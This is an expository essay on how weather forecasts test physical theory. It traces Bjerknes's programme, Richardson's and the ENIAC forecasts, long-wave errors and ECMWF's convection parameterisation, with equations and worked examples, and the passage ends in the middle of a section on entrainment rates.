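# Weather forecasting as a test of physical theory

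## How a weather forecast can test physics

Numerical weather prediction computes future weather from present weather. A computer starts from an estimate of the state of the atmosphere and applies equations for how air moves, warms, cools and exchanges water to calculate the state a few minutes later. Repeating this step extends the forecast to days or weeks. Forecasting centres do this several times a day, and within days they can compare the result with the actual weather. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, call the ability to predict an experiment's outcome a touchstone of scientific understanding, and they treat forecast accuracy as the equivalent test in meteorology. When a forecast is accurate, what does that show about the physics used to compute it?

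Two kinds of program now produce global forecasts. A physics-based model solves physical equations to calculate the atmosphere's next state from its current one. A learned model is a neural network trained on past weather data to predict the next state. It has no physical equations built in. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves the weather services of its member states, runs one of each and upgraded both on the same day in May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026).

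### Bjerknes's programme

The Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes published the plan behind the physics-based model in 1904, before the computer was invented. His short paper appeared in Spanish in 2000 as *El problema de la predicción del tiempo desde el punto de vista*. He wrote that rational forecasting requires knowing accurately enough both the state of the atmosphere at a given moment and the laws by which one state develops into the next. He called the two corresponding steps diagnostic and prognostic, terms he borrowed from medicine, as Lynch recounts in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, a historical chapter.

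The diagnosis required seven numbers at every point: pressure, temperature, density, humidity and the three components of the wind. For the prognosis Bjerknes listed seven equations: three for motion, one for the conservation of mass, the gas law, and the two laws of thermodynamics. Lynch notes that Bjerknes should have listed an equation for the conservation of water instead of the second law of thermodynamics. With seven equations for seven unknowns, physics in principle determined the answer. An exact solution was not feasible, since mathematicians had been unable to solve even the motion of three bodies under Newton's gravity. Bjerknes proposed to work with charts instead, redrawing them hour by hour and keeping only averages over about a degree of latitude.

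Bjerknes acknowledged that in 1904 the daily weather service had no observations from the sea or the upper air. The physical laws were also hard to apply to friction, because the coefficients that physicists had measured in the laboratory did not apply to the averaged motion of huge air masses. Forecasters would have to rely on empirical estimates of the effective drag. The heat that air gains and loses, the evaporation from the sea and the share of cloud water that falls as rain were also very uncertain. Bjerknes expected continued work to yield better values.

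Near the end of the paper, Bjerknes proposed comparing the computed states with later observations, both to check the method and to correct its constants. Using the same observations for both purposes weakens the check. Adjusting uncertain numbers in a model until its output agrees better with observations is called tuning. If a forecaster tunes the friction constant until Tuesday's forecast fits the observations, that fit is no longer much evidence that the friction formula is right. Bjerknes does not seem to have worried about this. In his inaugural lecture at Leipzig, where he became director of a new geophysical institute in 1912, he declared that science would have its victory "if only the calculation shall agree with the facts".

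### One forecast cycle

Modern centres still follow Bjerknes's two steps, but they have joined them into a loop.

Forecasting begins with observations. *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ECMWF receives about 800 million a day and, after quality control, makes about 60 million available to its forecasting system. Most come from some 90 satellite instruments, and the rest come from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. The satellite instruments measure radiation, from which temperature and humidity have to be inferred. Each gas absorbs and emits radiation at its own wavelengths, so the centre can work out which temperatures and humidities would account for the signal, but doing so takes a good deal of physics before the forecast is run.

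Observations have errors and leave large gaps, so they cannot supply the starting state alone. Data assimilation combines a short earlier forecast with the new observations to estimate the present state. Meteorologists call the short forecast the background and the resulting estimate the analysis. For a single temperature the arithmetic is simple:

T_analysis = T_background + K × (T_observed − T_background), with K = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_o²)

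Here σ_b is the typical error of the background and σ_o that of the observation. Suppose the background is 10 °C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 12 °C with a typical error of 2 degrees, mostly because a reading at one point can differ from the average over a wide area. Then K is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and the analysis is 10.4 °C. The correction of 0.4 degrees is called the analysis increment.

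A forecasting centre has to do this for the whole atmosphere at once. Since 1997, ECMWF has used a method called four-dimensional variational assimilation, or 4D-Var. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* explains that 4D-Var repeatedly adjusts the starting state of the short forecast to bring the forecast closer to the observations in both space and time, while respecting physical laws. The current system uses a 12-hour window of observations. Because the adjusted state has to evolve by the model's equations, a measurement of one quantity can also correct others that nobody measured.

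The model steps forward in time from the analysis. ECMWF's grid has points about 9 km apart and 137 vertical levels. A grid of this kind has 6,599,680 columns, according to ESiWACE, a European project on weather and climate computing, so the program must update about 900 million boxes of air at every step. Small errors in the starting state grow during the forecast, so the centre also runs an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states or model versions. A forecast's lead time is how far ahead it extends.

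The last step is verification, in which meteorologists score forecasts against later observations or analyses. Accuracy alone is a poor measure, because anyone can correctly forecast a dry day in the Sahara. Meteorologists therefore look for skill, which is accuracy relative to a simple baseline such as the average climate or an assumption of no change.

A short forecast from the latest analysis becomes the background for the next analysis. This complicates the use of forecasts as evidence, because the analysis that many scores treat as the truth is itself partly a product of the model. The effect is small where observations are dense, but where they are sparse the analysis stays close to the background, and an error shared by the forecast and the analysis will not show up in the score. The system can also discard evidence of the model's errors. ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* warns that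 the centre rejects data that contradict the background, and that this can be a mistake, as when it rejects buoy readings taken near a hurricane. Comparing forecasts directly with instrument readings avoids part of the problem.

Centres also run the assimilation over past decades with one fixed model and assimilation system, producing a series of analyses called a reanalysis. They keep the system fixed so that a model upgrade is not mistaken for a change in the weather. The best-known reanalysis is ECMWF's ERA5, and Modigliani and colleagues report that its successor, ERA6, is in production.

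### Laws, approximations and formulas

"The physics" of a model covers three rather different things, and a forecast tests them to very different degrees.

The most basic part of a weather model is a set of fundamental laws: Newton's laws of motion as they apply to fluids, the conservation of mass and energy, and the gas law. These are not in serious doubt. If a forecast misses a storm, no meteorologist concludes that energy is not conserved, because the evidence for conservation comes from far better controlled experiments and the model has many more likely sources of error. For the same reason, a successful forecast adds almost no support for the laws. It can, however, help show whether the list of laws and influences is complete. Bjerknes accepted that unknown cosmic effects might play a part, or that electrical and optical phenomena might affect the weather more strongly than anyone suspected.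 He left them out only because he thought the simplest problem should be tried first. Good forecasts that omit such influences are evidence that they do not matter much over a few days.

A forecast also tests the approximations used to compute it. No one can solve the equations exactly, so the program replaces continuous air with a grid and continuous time with steps, and it often simplifies the equations as well. ECMWF's routine forecasts, for example, still use the hydrostatic approximation, which takes the pressure at any height to equal the weight of the air above and neglects the air's vertical acceleration. This is not strictly true, and it is badly wrong inside a vigorous thunderstorm. Yet *Fifty years of Earth system modelling at ECMWF* (2025) describes the approximation as extremely successful, while noting that weather services routinely do without it in high-resolution models of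 limited areas. Forecast success can show that an approximation is good enough for a given grid spacing and lead time, but not that it is true.

The third ingredient is the parameterisations, which are formulas that estimate the average effect of processes smaller than the model's grid from quantities the model resolves. The standard example is convection, the rise of warm, moist air in showers and thunderstorms. Many convective clouds are narrower than a 9 km grid box, so the program has to estimate their combined rain and heating from the average temperature, humidity and wind in the box. Physical reasoning guides the choice of formula, but the fundamental laws do not determine a single correct one. Some parameterisations also contain more basic physics than others. Bauer and colleagues point out that the formulas for radiation account for the underlying small-scale physics and look much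 the same in coarse and fine models, whereas those for deep convection depend critically on the grid spacing.

Forecast success could teach us something new about mechanisms mostly at this third level, and a recent change to ECMWF's model is an example. In earlier versions, showery rain tended to stay in one place when it should have moved inland from the coast. *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, by Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, describes a revision that passes much of this rain from the convection formula to the cloud formula, where the wind can carry it and some of it can evaporate. Rain forecasts for Europe and the United States then agreed better with radar. This is decent evidence for the revised treatment, because rain that could not drift would produce the kind of error that shrank.

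The evidence about convection is not conclusive, though, because the same upgrade also introduced a new ocean model, a new description of airborne particles and a different order of calculation. Forecasts of tropical wind and temperature at two standard levels improved by up to 7%. Forecasts of relative humidity high in the troposphere got worse by around 2%, and those of tropical temperature near the ground by 1–2%. Nobody can tell from scores like these how much of each change is due to the treatment of convection.

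### What is unusual about weather as a test

A weather forecast is on record before the event, and the rules for scoring it are also set beforehand. ECMWF, for example, follows guidelines in a manual published by the World Meteorological Organization. Forecasts can be checked within days, across the whole globe, and the process then repeats. In many other fields that study large, complicated systems, predictions take decades to test, or the modeller already knows the outcome when building the model. Bauer and colleagues consider daily, global checking a fundamental advantage of weather forecasting over many other sciences.

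ECMWF produces forecasts four times a day, or about 1,460 times a year. These are not independent trials, because consecutive forecasts deal with much the same weather and share much of their starting information, but there are enough of them that a run of luck could not last long. Developers also test new model versions on past dates, but only the live forecasts are strictly predictions, because the outcomes for past dates are already in the archive.

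What frequent checking cannot do is expose a mistake that another mistake hides every time.

### From skill to mechanism

The inference from skill to mechanism starts with a model that describes some process, such as the way thunderstorms carry heat upward. If the model's forecasts are skilful month after month, the description is probably about right, because such skill would be surprising if the description were badly wrong. Many meteorologists would recognise this idea. ECMWF's guide for forecasters opens with a 1974 remark by the Swedish meteorologist Tor Bergeron, which allows for exceptions: "Behind good forecast practices are often hidden good theories".

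Meteorologists speak of compensating errors when two or more mistakes in a model partly cancel, so that the output looks right. For example, a commuter believes that her road to work is 120 km long and that her car averages 60 km/h, so she predicts a journey of two hours. The road is actually 180 km long and the car averages 90 km/h. Because both beliefs are wrong by the same factor, the errors cancel and her prediction is right every working day. She could detect the problem by checking the odometer after half an hour, when it would show 45 km instead of the 30 km she expects, or by timing a trip on a road whose length she knows. If she corrected only the speed, her prediction would drop to 80 minutes and become much worse, even though her beliefs had become more accurate.

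A forecast can also succeed without any account of the mechanism. In 1922 Lewis Fry Richardson, the English scientist who first tried to carry out Bjerknes's programme by hand, described how forecasters at the British Meteorological Office used an index of old weather maps. They looked for a past map that resembled the present one and assumed that the atmosphere would behave as it had then. Lynch quotes Richardson's dry comment that the method involved "no troublesome calculation". Richardson doubted that a present map would ever have an exact match in the index. Even if the method had worked well, its success would have shown only that weather patterns recur, not why.

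A physics-based model is in a better position to support a causal conclusion, because its equations do describe causes. In *Simulation and Understanding in the Study of Weather and Climate*, the philosopher of science Wendy Parker considers how such a model can test the hypothesis that a set of causes is sufficient to produce a phenomenon. Scientists write equations for how the causes interact, compute the consequences, and see whether the phenomenon appears. If it does, that is evidence for the hypothesis, provided that the equations represent the causes adequately and that numerical errors or programming mistakes have not produced the result.

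Showing that a set of causes could produce a phenomenon does not establish that it did, because a different set might also be sufficient. Parker gives an example from the first years of computer simulation. Simple models with few causal factors had produced something very like the travelling low-pressure systems of the middle latitudes, and the American meteorologist Jule Charney concluded in 1955 that the actual cause of these storms was now known. Parker thinks he went too far, because no one had tested the rival hypotheses in the same way. Similarly, the convection formula in a model that forecasts skilfully may describe what thunderstorms do, but a formula based on a different idea of what happens inside the cloud might have produced an equally good forecast of the week's weather.

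## The equations of motion and three early tests of them

Physics-based models still solve equations close to those Bjerknes listed in 1904. Meteorologists call them the primitive equations because they are close to the basic laws and have not yet been simplified to suit one kind of motion. *Richardson's Dream* (Lynch, 2005), a lecture on the origins of scientific forecasting, gives them in full. The version below omits two small terms for the Earth's curvature.

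| Law | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum, eastward | du/dt = f v − (1/ρ) ∂p/∂x − F_x | Rotation, pressure differences and friction change the eastward wind |
| Momentum, northward | dv/dt = −f u − (1/ρ) ∂p/∂y − F_y | The same influences change the northward wind |
| Hydrostatic balance | ∂p/∂z = −g ρ | Pressure falls with height as less air remains overhead |
| Mass | ∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρV) | Density rises where more air flows in than out |
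| Heat | dT/dt = −(γ − 1) T ∇·V + Q/c_v | Compression and heating warm the air, and expansion cools it |
| Moisture | ∂ρ_w/∂t = −∇·(ρ_w V) + sources − sinks | Wind, evaporation and rain change the amount of water |
| Gas law | p = R ρ T | Pressure depends on density and temperature |

The eastward, northward and upward components of the wind are u, v and w, and V is the wind vector. The other unknowns are pressure p, density ρ, temperature T and the mass of water per cubic metre, ρ_w. The Coriolis parameter f represents the effect of the Earth's rotation and equals twice the rotation rate times the sine of the latitude, or about 0.0001 per second in the middle latitudes. The constants g, R, c_v and γ describe gravity and the properties of air, and ∇· measures the net outflow from a small volume. Friction F, heating Q and the sources and sinks of water need parameterisations because they include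 the effects of clouds, radiation and turbulence at scales too small for the grid.

The symbol d/dt means the rate of change for a parcel of air as it travels. At a fixed place, the wind also brings in different air, a process meteorologists call advection. To calculate it, a program multiplies the wind by the gradient of whatever the wind carries, including its own momentum. The equations therefore multiply unknowns together, which is the main reason nobody can solve them with pen and paper.

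Because hydrostatic balance replaces an equation for vertical acceleration, the program has to work out w from the other variables. Geostrophic balance is a stronger approximation. In large weather systems away from the equator and the ground, the pressure force and the effect of rotation nearly cancel:

f v ≈ (1/ρ) ∂p/∂x and f u ≈ −(1/ρ) ∂p/∂y

When the pressure force and the Coriolis force balance, the wind blows along the lines of equal pressure instead of straight from high to low. Near sea level, a pressure difference of 1 hPa per 100 km corresponds to a wind of about 8 m/s. The primitive equations do not impose this balance, which cannot be exact because air in perfect balance would never speed up or slow down.

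A finite grid also adds errors. The program replaces each gradient with a difference between neighbouring points, so that ∂T/∂x becomes [T(x + Δx) − T(x − Δx)] / 2Δx. It steps forward in time similarly, adding 2Δt times the present rate of change to the previous value. In 1928 Courant, Friedrichs and Lewy showed that the time step cannot be too long. Roughly, the fastest wave the equations allow must not cross more than one grid interval per step. If it does, small errors grow until they overwhelm the forecast.

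### Richardson's forecast

Richardson tested the primitive equations on real weather by calculating how pressure and wind would change at two points in central Europe on 20 May 1910, a date he chose because it had the most complete observations he could find. This was a hindcast, a forecast of weather already on record. According to Lynch's lecture, the arithmetic took Richardson two years. He calculated that surface pressure would rise by 145 hPa in six hours, about a seventh of normal surface pressure, but the observed pressure had hardly changed.

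Richardson printed the result in his 1922 book and correctly blamed the starting winds. He called the forecast "a fairly correct deduction from a somewhat unnatural initial distribution".

Surface pressure is the weight of the air overhead, so it rises when more air flows into a column than out of it. The Austrian meteorologist Max Margules had pointed out in 1904 that computing pressure this way requires knowing the winds with unrealistic precision. Lynch gives the example of a box of air 15 km wide over Zürich. If the west wind enters the box 1 m/s faster than it leaves, the pressure rises by about 7 Pa per second, and at that rate it would double in about four hours. By the same arithmetic, an excess of less than 3 m/s across a region 400 km wide would produce Richardson's 145 hPa rise. Wind charts drawn from a few scattered balloon ascents could be wrong by that much.

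In the atmosphere such an excess does not last. The rising pressure pushes air back out, and the disturbance spreads as gravity waves, in which air overshoots its resting level and gravity pulls it back. The pressure rises and falls quickly and ends near where it began. Richardson had calculated only the initial rate of change and assumed it would hold for six hours.

Lynch (2007) reports a test of this explanation in *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling*. He built a computer model with Richardson's equations and grid, leaving out only minor physical processes, and ran it from Richardson's starting data. It gave a pressure rise of 145.4 hPa, compared with 145.1 hPa in the original forecast. He then used a digital filter to remove fast oscillations from the starting data, which brought the winds and pressures into balance, and ran the same model again. This time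 the surface pressure fell by 0.9 hPa in six hours. Since only the starting data had changed, the equations did not cause the absurd forecast.

The second run, however, is weak evidence for the equations. Filtering out the fast oscillations almost guarantees a small pressure change, and a forecaster who assumed no change would have done as well on that day.

Felix Exner, working in Vienna, had already made a better-looking forecast than Richardson's with cruder physics, so ranking the two theories by their forecasts would have favored the less complete one. Exner assumed geostrophic balance, constant heating and a steady west wind that carried the pressure pattern along. His map of the pressure changes over four hours on 3 January 1895 was realistic. His method made no direct use of the mass equation, so small errors in the wind could not spoil his forecast as they did Richardson's.

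### The ENIAC forecasts

In 1946 the mathematician John von Neumann started a project at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to forecast the weather by electronic computer. His group first planned to use the primitive equations. *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) describes two obstacles. Gravity waves travel so fast that the calculation would have needed very short time steps, and observations were too inaccurate to show where air was converging, a problem Richardson had also faced. Charney, who led the project from 1948, derived a simplified set of equations that excludes gravity waves and needs only the pressure field to start from. The available computer could not handle even these equations in three dimensions, so the group reduced the atmosphere to a single layer.

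The equation for this layer follows from the two momentum equations. Leave out friction, and suppose that the wind does not change with height. The vorticity, ζ = ∂v/∂x − ∂u/∂y, is the spin of the air about a vertical axis, positive when anticlockwise. Take the gradient of the northward equation in the x direction, and subtract the gradient of the eastward equation in the y direction. If density is uniform across the layer, the pressure terms cancel, which leaves

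d(ζ + f)/dt = −(ζ + f)(∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y)

The sum ζ + f is the absolute vorticity, the air's own spin plus the spin it has from the rotating Earth. The last bracket is the horizontal divergence, which is positive where air spreads out and negative where it converges. Converging air spins faster, as a skater does when she pulls in her arms. Now assume that the divergence is zero everywhere:

d(ζ + f)/dt = 0

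Under the barotropic vorticity equation, every parcel of air keeps its absolute vorticity as it moves. Geostrophic balance gives both the wind and the vorticity from the height of the 500 hPa surface, which leaves one unknown instead of seven. At each step the program computes the vorticity from the heights, moves it with the wind and solves for the new heights.

This simplification leaves out temperature, moisture, mountains and vertical motion. It also leaves out the main way storms grow, which is by drawing energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. Meteorologists call such effects baroclinic.

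In March 1950 five meteorologists used ENIAC, the first multipurpose electronic digital computer, to solve the equation at an army laboratory in Maryland. Working for 33 days and nights with few breaks, they produced four 24-hour forecasts for dates in early 1949, on a grid of 19 by 16 points about 736 km apart. Each forecast took about 24 hours to compute. In *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation*, Charney, Fjørtoft and von Neumann (1950) called the forecast from 5 January "uniformly poor". It moved a deep low over the United States much too slowly and distorted its shape. The forecasts from 30 and 31 January correctly predicted a large shift of the winds over the North Sea and western Europe. The forecast from 13 February was hard to judge because there were almost no observations over the Atlantic.

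Charney and his colleagues judged the maps by eye. Lynch later recreated the forecasts from a modern reanalysis and used two measures to compare them with persistence, the assumption that nothing will change. The root-mean-square (RMS) error measures how far the forecast heights were from the actual ones. The S1 score measures errors in the gradients of height, which determine the wind. Lower values are better for both.

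| Start of forecast, 1949 | RMS error, ENIAC method (m) | RMS error, persistence (m) | S1, ENIAC method | S1, persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | 113 | 95 | 61 | 62 |
| 30 January | 99 | 115 | 46 | 63 |
| 31 January | 93 | 89 | 46 | 58 |
| 13 February | 82 | 81 | 39 | 50 |

Persistence has the lower RMS error in three of the four cases, though two of those margins are narrow. The computed forecasts have the better S1 score in all four, three times clearly. Much of the disagreement between the two measures comes from the average height over the whole map, which the forecasts got wrong by 31 to 56 m. This offset adds to the RMS error but does not affect the gradients, which S1 measures. With the offset subtracted, the ENIAC method has a lower RMS error than persistence in three cases, one of them by less than a metre. Richardson had run a simpler test in the 1950s, when Charney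 sent him the maps. He asked his wife Dorothy to compare each computed forecast with an assumption of no change, and she thought the computed ones were marginally better on average.

Meteorologists received the 1950 forecasts with great enthusiasm. Fjørtoft recalled "a rather electrifying effect" on meteorologists around the world, and Richardson wrote of an enormous scientific advance. Davies (2005), in *Conformity to observations and the development of weather prediction*, argues that meteorologists have been inconsistent in judging forecasts by their agreement with observations. They used this standard to criticize one early attempt at forecasting harshly and to dismiss others summarily, and in another case they ignored it. The 1950 forecasts support his argument, since meteorologists praised them based on quite modest agreement with observations.

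There was still a reasonable case for the enthusiasm, because even a forecast that barely beats persistence can settle some scientific questions. Phillips (1987), in *Development of a Scientific Basis for Weather Prediction*, says that nobody today would consider the forecasts very good. He thinks they succeeded scientifically by showing that a meaningful forecast was possible from ordinary balloon data, without measuring the small difference between the true wind and the geostrophic wind, which had ruined Richardson's attempt.

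This drastic simplification could work because its false assumptions caused little error under the conditions of the test. Charney and his colleagues had chosen a level close to the height where the horizontal divergence passes through zero, so the term they had dropped was small there. They also had evidence that baroclinic growth comes in sporadic, local bursts. Between the bursts, over a single day, upper-air patterns change mostly because the wind carries vorticity from place to place, a process the equation includes. Further trials supported this. Bolin's *Numerical Forecasting with the Barotropic Model* (1955) extended the method to three days, and the height changes in its most successful forecast had a correlation of 0.87 with the observed ones.

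Of 20 troughs (elongated areas of low pressure) in the ENIAC forecasts, 16 moved too slowly and none moved too fast. Charney and colleagues did not think the coarse grid was responsible, because they believed that finite differences do not systematically underestimate the wind speed. They suspected that the level with no divergence lay above 500 hPa, where winds are stronger. But centred differences underestimate the gradients in any wave. For a wave 4,000 km long on a 736 km grid, the shortfall is about a fifth, and it slows the wave down. Either error would slow the troughs, and the four forecasts could not show which was responsible. Lynch identified a smaller fault, a term the group had neglected when converting heights to vorticity. When he reran the forecasts in a form that avoids this, the RMS error fell in all four.

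More realistic physics did not improve routine forecasts at first. The Princeton group built two- and three-level models, which can represent baroclinic growth, and after some tuning these reproduced a severe American storm of Thanksgiving 1950 reasonably well. The central problem of forecasting seemed solved, but Lynch calls that success something of a fluke, because the multi-level models were consistently worse than the single-layer equation in regular use. American forecasters started with a three-level model in 1955 and had gone back to one level by 1958.

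### The waves that ran backwards

The single-layer equation had a fault that the ENIAC forecasts could hardly have revealed. The Swedish-born meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby had used the same equation in 1939 to calculate how fast large waves in the westerly winds should travel. As Madden (2007) notes in a review of these waves, the formula let forecasters put numbers on what had been mostly qualitative judgements. It can be written

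c = U − β/k²

where c is the eastward speed of the wave, U the average west wind, β the rate at which f increases towards the north, and k is 2π divided by the wavelength. Air that moves north enters a region of larger f. To keep ζ + f constant it has to lose some of its own spin, so it curves clockwise, back towards the south. Air that has moved south curves the other way. The effect pushes the wave pattern west through the air, while the wind carries it east. Long waves curve gently and have little spin of their own, so a given change in f alters them more quickly.

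If U = 15 m/s and β = 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ per metre per second, a wavelength of 6,000 km gives a k² of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹² per square metre and a β/k² of 14.6 m/s, so the wave almost stands still. Doubling the wavelength multiplies β/k² by four, to 58 m/s. A wave of 12,000 km should therefore move west at about 43 m/s, or about 3,700 km a day, but real waves of that size barely move.

The ENIAC grid was not much wider than one such wave, and the program held the heights at its edges constant, so the longest waves had little room to move. According to Phillips, Charney had already calculated that long waves could carry influences across the map alarmingly fast, but argued from experience with actual charts that this would not matter much for a one-day forecast. He was right about one-day forecasts, but later models had trouble with the long waves. Wood (1963), in *Numerical Prediction of Planetary-Scale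 Waves*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, says that early models moved these waves west at close to Rossby's speed. Wiin-Nielsen (1991), in a history of the period, counts the very long waves among the major obstacles to the first experimental forecasts.

Two repairs appeared in 1958. Paul Wolff simply held the longest waves stationary during the forecast, which made the results more nearly correct. George Cressman, who directed the American forecasting unit, changed the equation by allowing a small amount of horizontal divergence. This removed the assumption that had turned the right-hand side of the vorticity equation into zero. For a single layer of fluid with a free upper surface, the wave speed becomes

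c = (U − β/k²) / (1 + λ²/k²), with λ² = f²/(gH)

where H is the depth of the layer. As the wave moves, columns of air stretch and shrink, and the change in their spin partly offsets the effect of β. The correction is large only where k is small. With a depth of 8 km, the 12,000 km wave slows from 43 to 30 m/s westward, while a 4,000 km wave changes only from 8.5 to 8.1 m/s eastward. With a depth of 2 km the long wave slows to 15 m/s. The real atmosphere has no upper surface at which to measure H, so a modeller has some freedom to choose a value that gives good forecasts.

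The diagnosis was plausible because the errors were worst in the longest waves and slight in the medium-length ones, as one would expect if the missing term matters mainly at large scales. Wood also cites a theoretical analysis by A. P. Burger that did not depend on the scores. Burger found that for waves about as long as the Earth's radius, the vorticity equation describes a nearly stationary balance and is no longer useful for prediction. Divergence is too important to leave out at that scale.

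Better forecasts alone would not have shown this, because Wolff's repair also improved them without explaining why the waves stay put. Divergence was not the full explanation either. A steady west wind blowing over a mountain ridge can produce a standing wave, and the single-layer equation had no mountains. Rossby's westward-moving waves do exist. Phillips reports that Richard Lindzen and his collaborators, in a 1980s paper, identified height patterns in 500 hPa analyses that travelled west in agreement with theory. The theory of free waves survived, and the mistake in the early models was probably to treat the large stationary pattern as a free wave of this kind.

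The repairs were only partial. Wood wrote in 1963 that the models then in use, whether they had one level or several, still could not represent the longest waves correctly. In June 1966 the US National Meteorological Center introduced a six-level model based on the primitive equations, which do not assume zero divergence. The S1 score of its one-day 500 hPa forecasts immediately improved by about five points. The German weather service also began routine forecasts with the primitive equations that year, 44 years after Richardson published his forecast using them.

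## Parameterisations and their adjustable numbers

The primitive-equation models of 1966 no longer had to assume zero divergence, but they still needed parameterisations for friction, heating and water. This need comes from averaging, so more careful equations cannot remove it.

### What averaging leaves out

A model stores one vertical wind and one temperature for each grid box, and both are averages. To forecast the temperature, it also needs the heat that moving air carries upward. At any point this is proportional to the product of the vertical wind w and the potential temperature θ, which is the temperature the air would have at a standard pressure. Split each into its average over the box, written as a capital, and the local departure from that average:

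w = W + w′ and θ = Θ + θ′

The departures average to zero, so the average of the product is

average of wθ = WΘ + average of w′θ′

The grid values give WΘ but not the last term, the average of w′θ′, which depends on whether the rising air in the box is also the warm air. Suppose that a tenth of the box rises at 1.8 m/s and is 0.9 degrees warmer than the average, while the rest sinks at 0.2 m/s and is 0.1 degrees cooler. The average vertical wind is zero, and so is WΘ, but the average of w′θ′ is 0.18 degrees times metres per second. Near the ground, this is an upward heat flow of about 220 W/m², not much less than the 240 W/m² of sunlight that the Earth absorbs on average.

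One could derive a further equation for w′θ′. Tiedtke (1984), in *The general problem of parametrization*, a lecture at ECMWF, explains why this only postpones the problem: the new equation contains averages of triple products, which are unknown too. Sooner or later the modeller has to estimate an unknown average from quantities the model resolves. The simplest estimate treats eddies like heat conduction:

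average of w′θ′ = −K ∂Θ/∂z

In this approximation, heat flows from high potential temperature to low, at a rate set by the eddy diffusivity K. The equations of motion do not provide K, so "some empiricism is inevitable", as a lecturer at the University of Alberta told students. The approximation works better for small eddies than for thunderstorms, which can carry heat from near the ground to a height of 10 km in one sweep.

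Tiedtke thought that forecasters could ignore the effect of unresolved motion on the large-scale flow in forecasts of a day or two, but not in longer ones. If he was right, a good one-day forecast of 500 hPa height is weak evidence about parameterisations, and a good six-day forecast is stronger evidence.

### The processes and their uncertain numbers

ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) describes the parameterisations in the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), the centre's physics-based model. For an ensemble experiment, Ollinaho, Lock and colleagues picked 20 quantities in these formulas that are uncertain and important to the forecast (*Towards process-level representation of model uncertainties*, 2016). The table gives one example for each main process.

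| Process | What the formulas estimate | An uncertain quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Convection | Heat, water and momentum carried by showers and thunderstorms | Rate at which clouds mix with surrounding air |
| Clouds | Cloud cover, condensation, freezing, rain and snow | Average humidity at which cloud starts to form in a box |
| Radiation | Heating by sunlight, and heating and cooling by infrared | How far clouds at different heights overlap |
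| Turbulence | Vertical mixing by small eddies | Length scale of mixing in stable air |
| Mountain drag | Slowing of the wind by hills and ridges the grid misses | Strength of the drag from small hills |
| Exchange with land and sea | Heat, moisture and momentum passing between surface and air | Drag coefficient of the surface |

The program works through these processes one after another in each vertical column of boxes, computing a tendency for each, which is the rate at which the process changes temperature, wind or humidity. Most processes start from values that the previous one has already changed. Forbes (2025), in *Introduction to parametrization of sub-grid physical processes in the IFS*, warns that interactions between processes can matter as much as the details of any single scheme. For example, heating by convection roughly balances cooling by radiation above the lowest layer of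 the tropical atmosphere, so a model's temperatures will look right even if both are too weak by the same amount.

### A thunderstorm as a rising plume

ECMWF's convection scheme goes back to a design that Tiedtke published in 1989. ECMWF's *Convective Cloud Processes and Precipitation* explains that the scheme predicts only the effect of convective clouds on the air around them, not the individual clouds. The scheme represents all the convective clouds in a grid box with one rising plume and one sinking plume.

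At each step, the program first checks whether convection should occur. It lifts an imaginary parcel of slightly warmed and moistened air and calculates where cloud would form and how high the parcel would rise. If the cloud would be more than 200 hPa thick, the program treats the convection as deep.

It then follows the plume upward. Entrainment is the mixing of surrounding air into the plume, and detrainment is the loss of plume air to the surroundings. The mass flux M is the mass of air rising through each square metre of the box per second. It changes with height z according to

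dM/dz = (ε − δ) M

where ε is the entrainment rate and δ the detrainment rate, each the fraction of the plume's mass flux gained or lost per metre of ascent. With a constant ε and no detrainment, the mass flux grows exponentially, as e^(εz). An old rule for the entrainment rate is 0.2 divided by the radius of the plume, since a wide plume has less edge for its volume. The table shows the result of a 5 km ascent for three radii.

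| Plume radius | Entrainment rate | Final mass flux (start = 1) | Air taken in | Original air in final plume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 0.1 per km | 1.65 | 0.65 | 61% |
| 1 km | 0.2 per km | 2.72 | 1.72 | 37% |
| 500 m | 0.4 per km | 7.39 | 6.39 | 14% |

Starting from the middle row, halving the rate reduces the amount of air taken in by more than 60%, and doubling the rate almost quadruples that amount. Detrainment would reduce the mass flux but not change the last column, because the air that leaves has the same composition as the air that stays.

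The air that dilutes a rising plume is usually cooler and drier than the plume. Cloud droplets evaporate into it, which cools the plume further, and a heavily diluted plume soon stops rising. The entrainment rate therefore affects how high the clouds reach, where they heat the air and how much rain they produce, so it is an obvious number to vary in an experiment.

The rate in ECMWF's model is not constant. For deep convection it is

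ε = 0.00175 per metre × (1.3 − RH) × s³

where RH is the relative humidity of the surrounding air as a fraction. The factor s compares the water vapour that air can hold at a given height with what it can hold at cloud base. At cloud base s is 1, so the rate is about 0.9 per km in surroundings with 80% humidity and 1.6 per km at 40%. Higher up, where colder air can hold only half as much vapour, the rate falls to an eighth of these values.

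Finally, the program calculates how much air enters the plume at cloud base. It assumes that convection uses up the energy available to rising air over an adjustment time of 12 minutes to 3 hours, which depends mainly on the cloud's depth and the speed of the updraught. *Convection II*, an ECMWF training lecture, lists how the plumes then change the box averages: air between the clouds sinks and warms, cloud air spreads into the surroundings, and evaporating cloud and rain cool the air.

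### Where the numbers come from

Some of this scheme follows from theory, and no forecaster would alter those parts to get a better score. Conservation of mass determines the form of the mass-flux equation, and thermodynamics determines how much heat a kilogram of condensing vapour releases.

Field measurements and finer simulations supply a second part. Observations show that humidity at middle levels strongly controls the height of cloud tops, and simulations fine enough to represent clouds directly showed that plumes entrain more in dry air. These findings justify the humidity term in ECMWF's entrainment formula, but not its exact shape, which the centre describes as the simplest way to represent the effect. There is much less evidence for the sinking plume. ECMWF calls entrainment there "highly uncertain as relevant data are not available", but the program still needs a value, so it uses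 0.2 per km for turbulent mixing.

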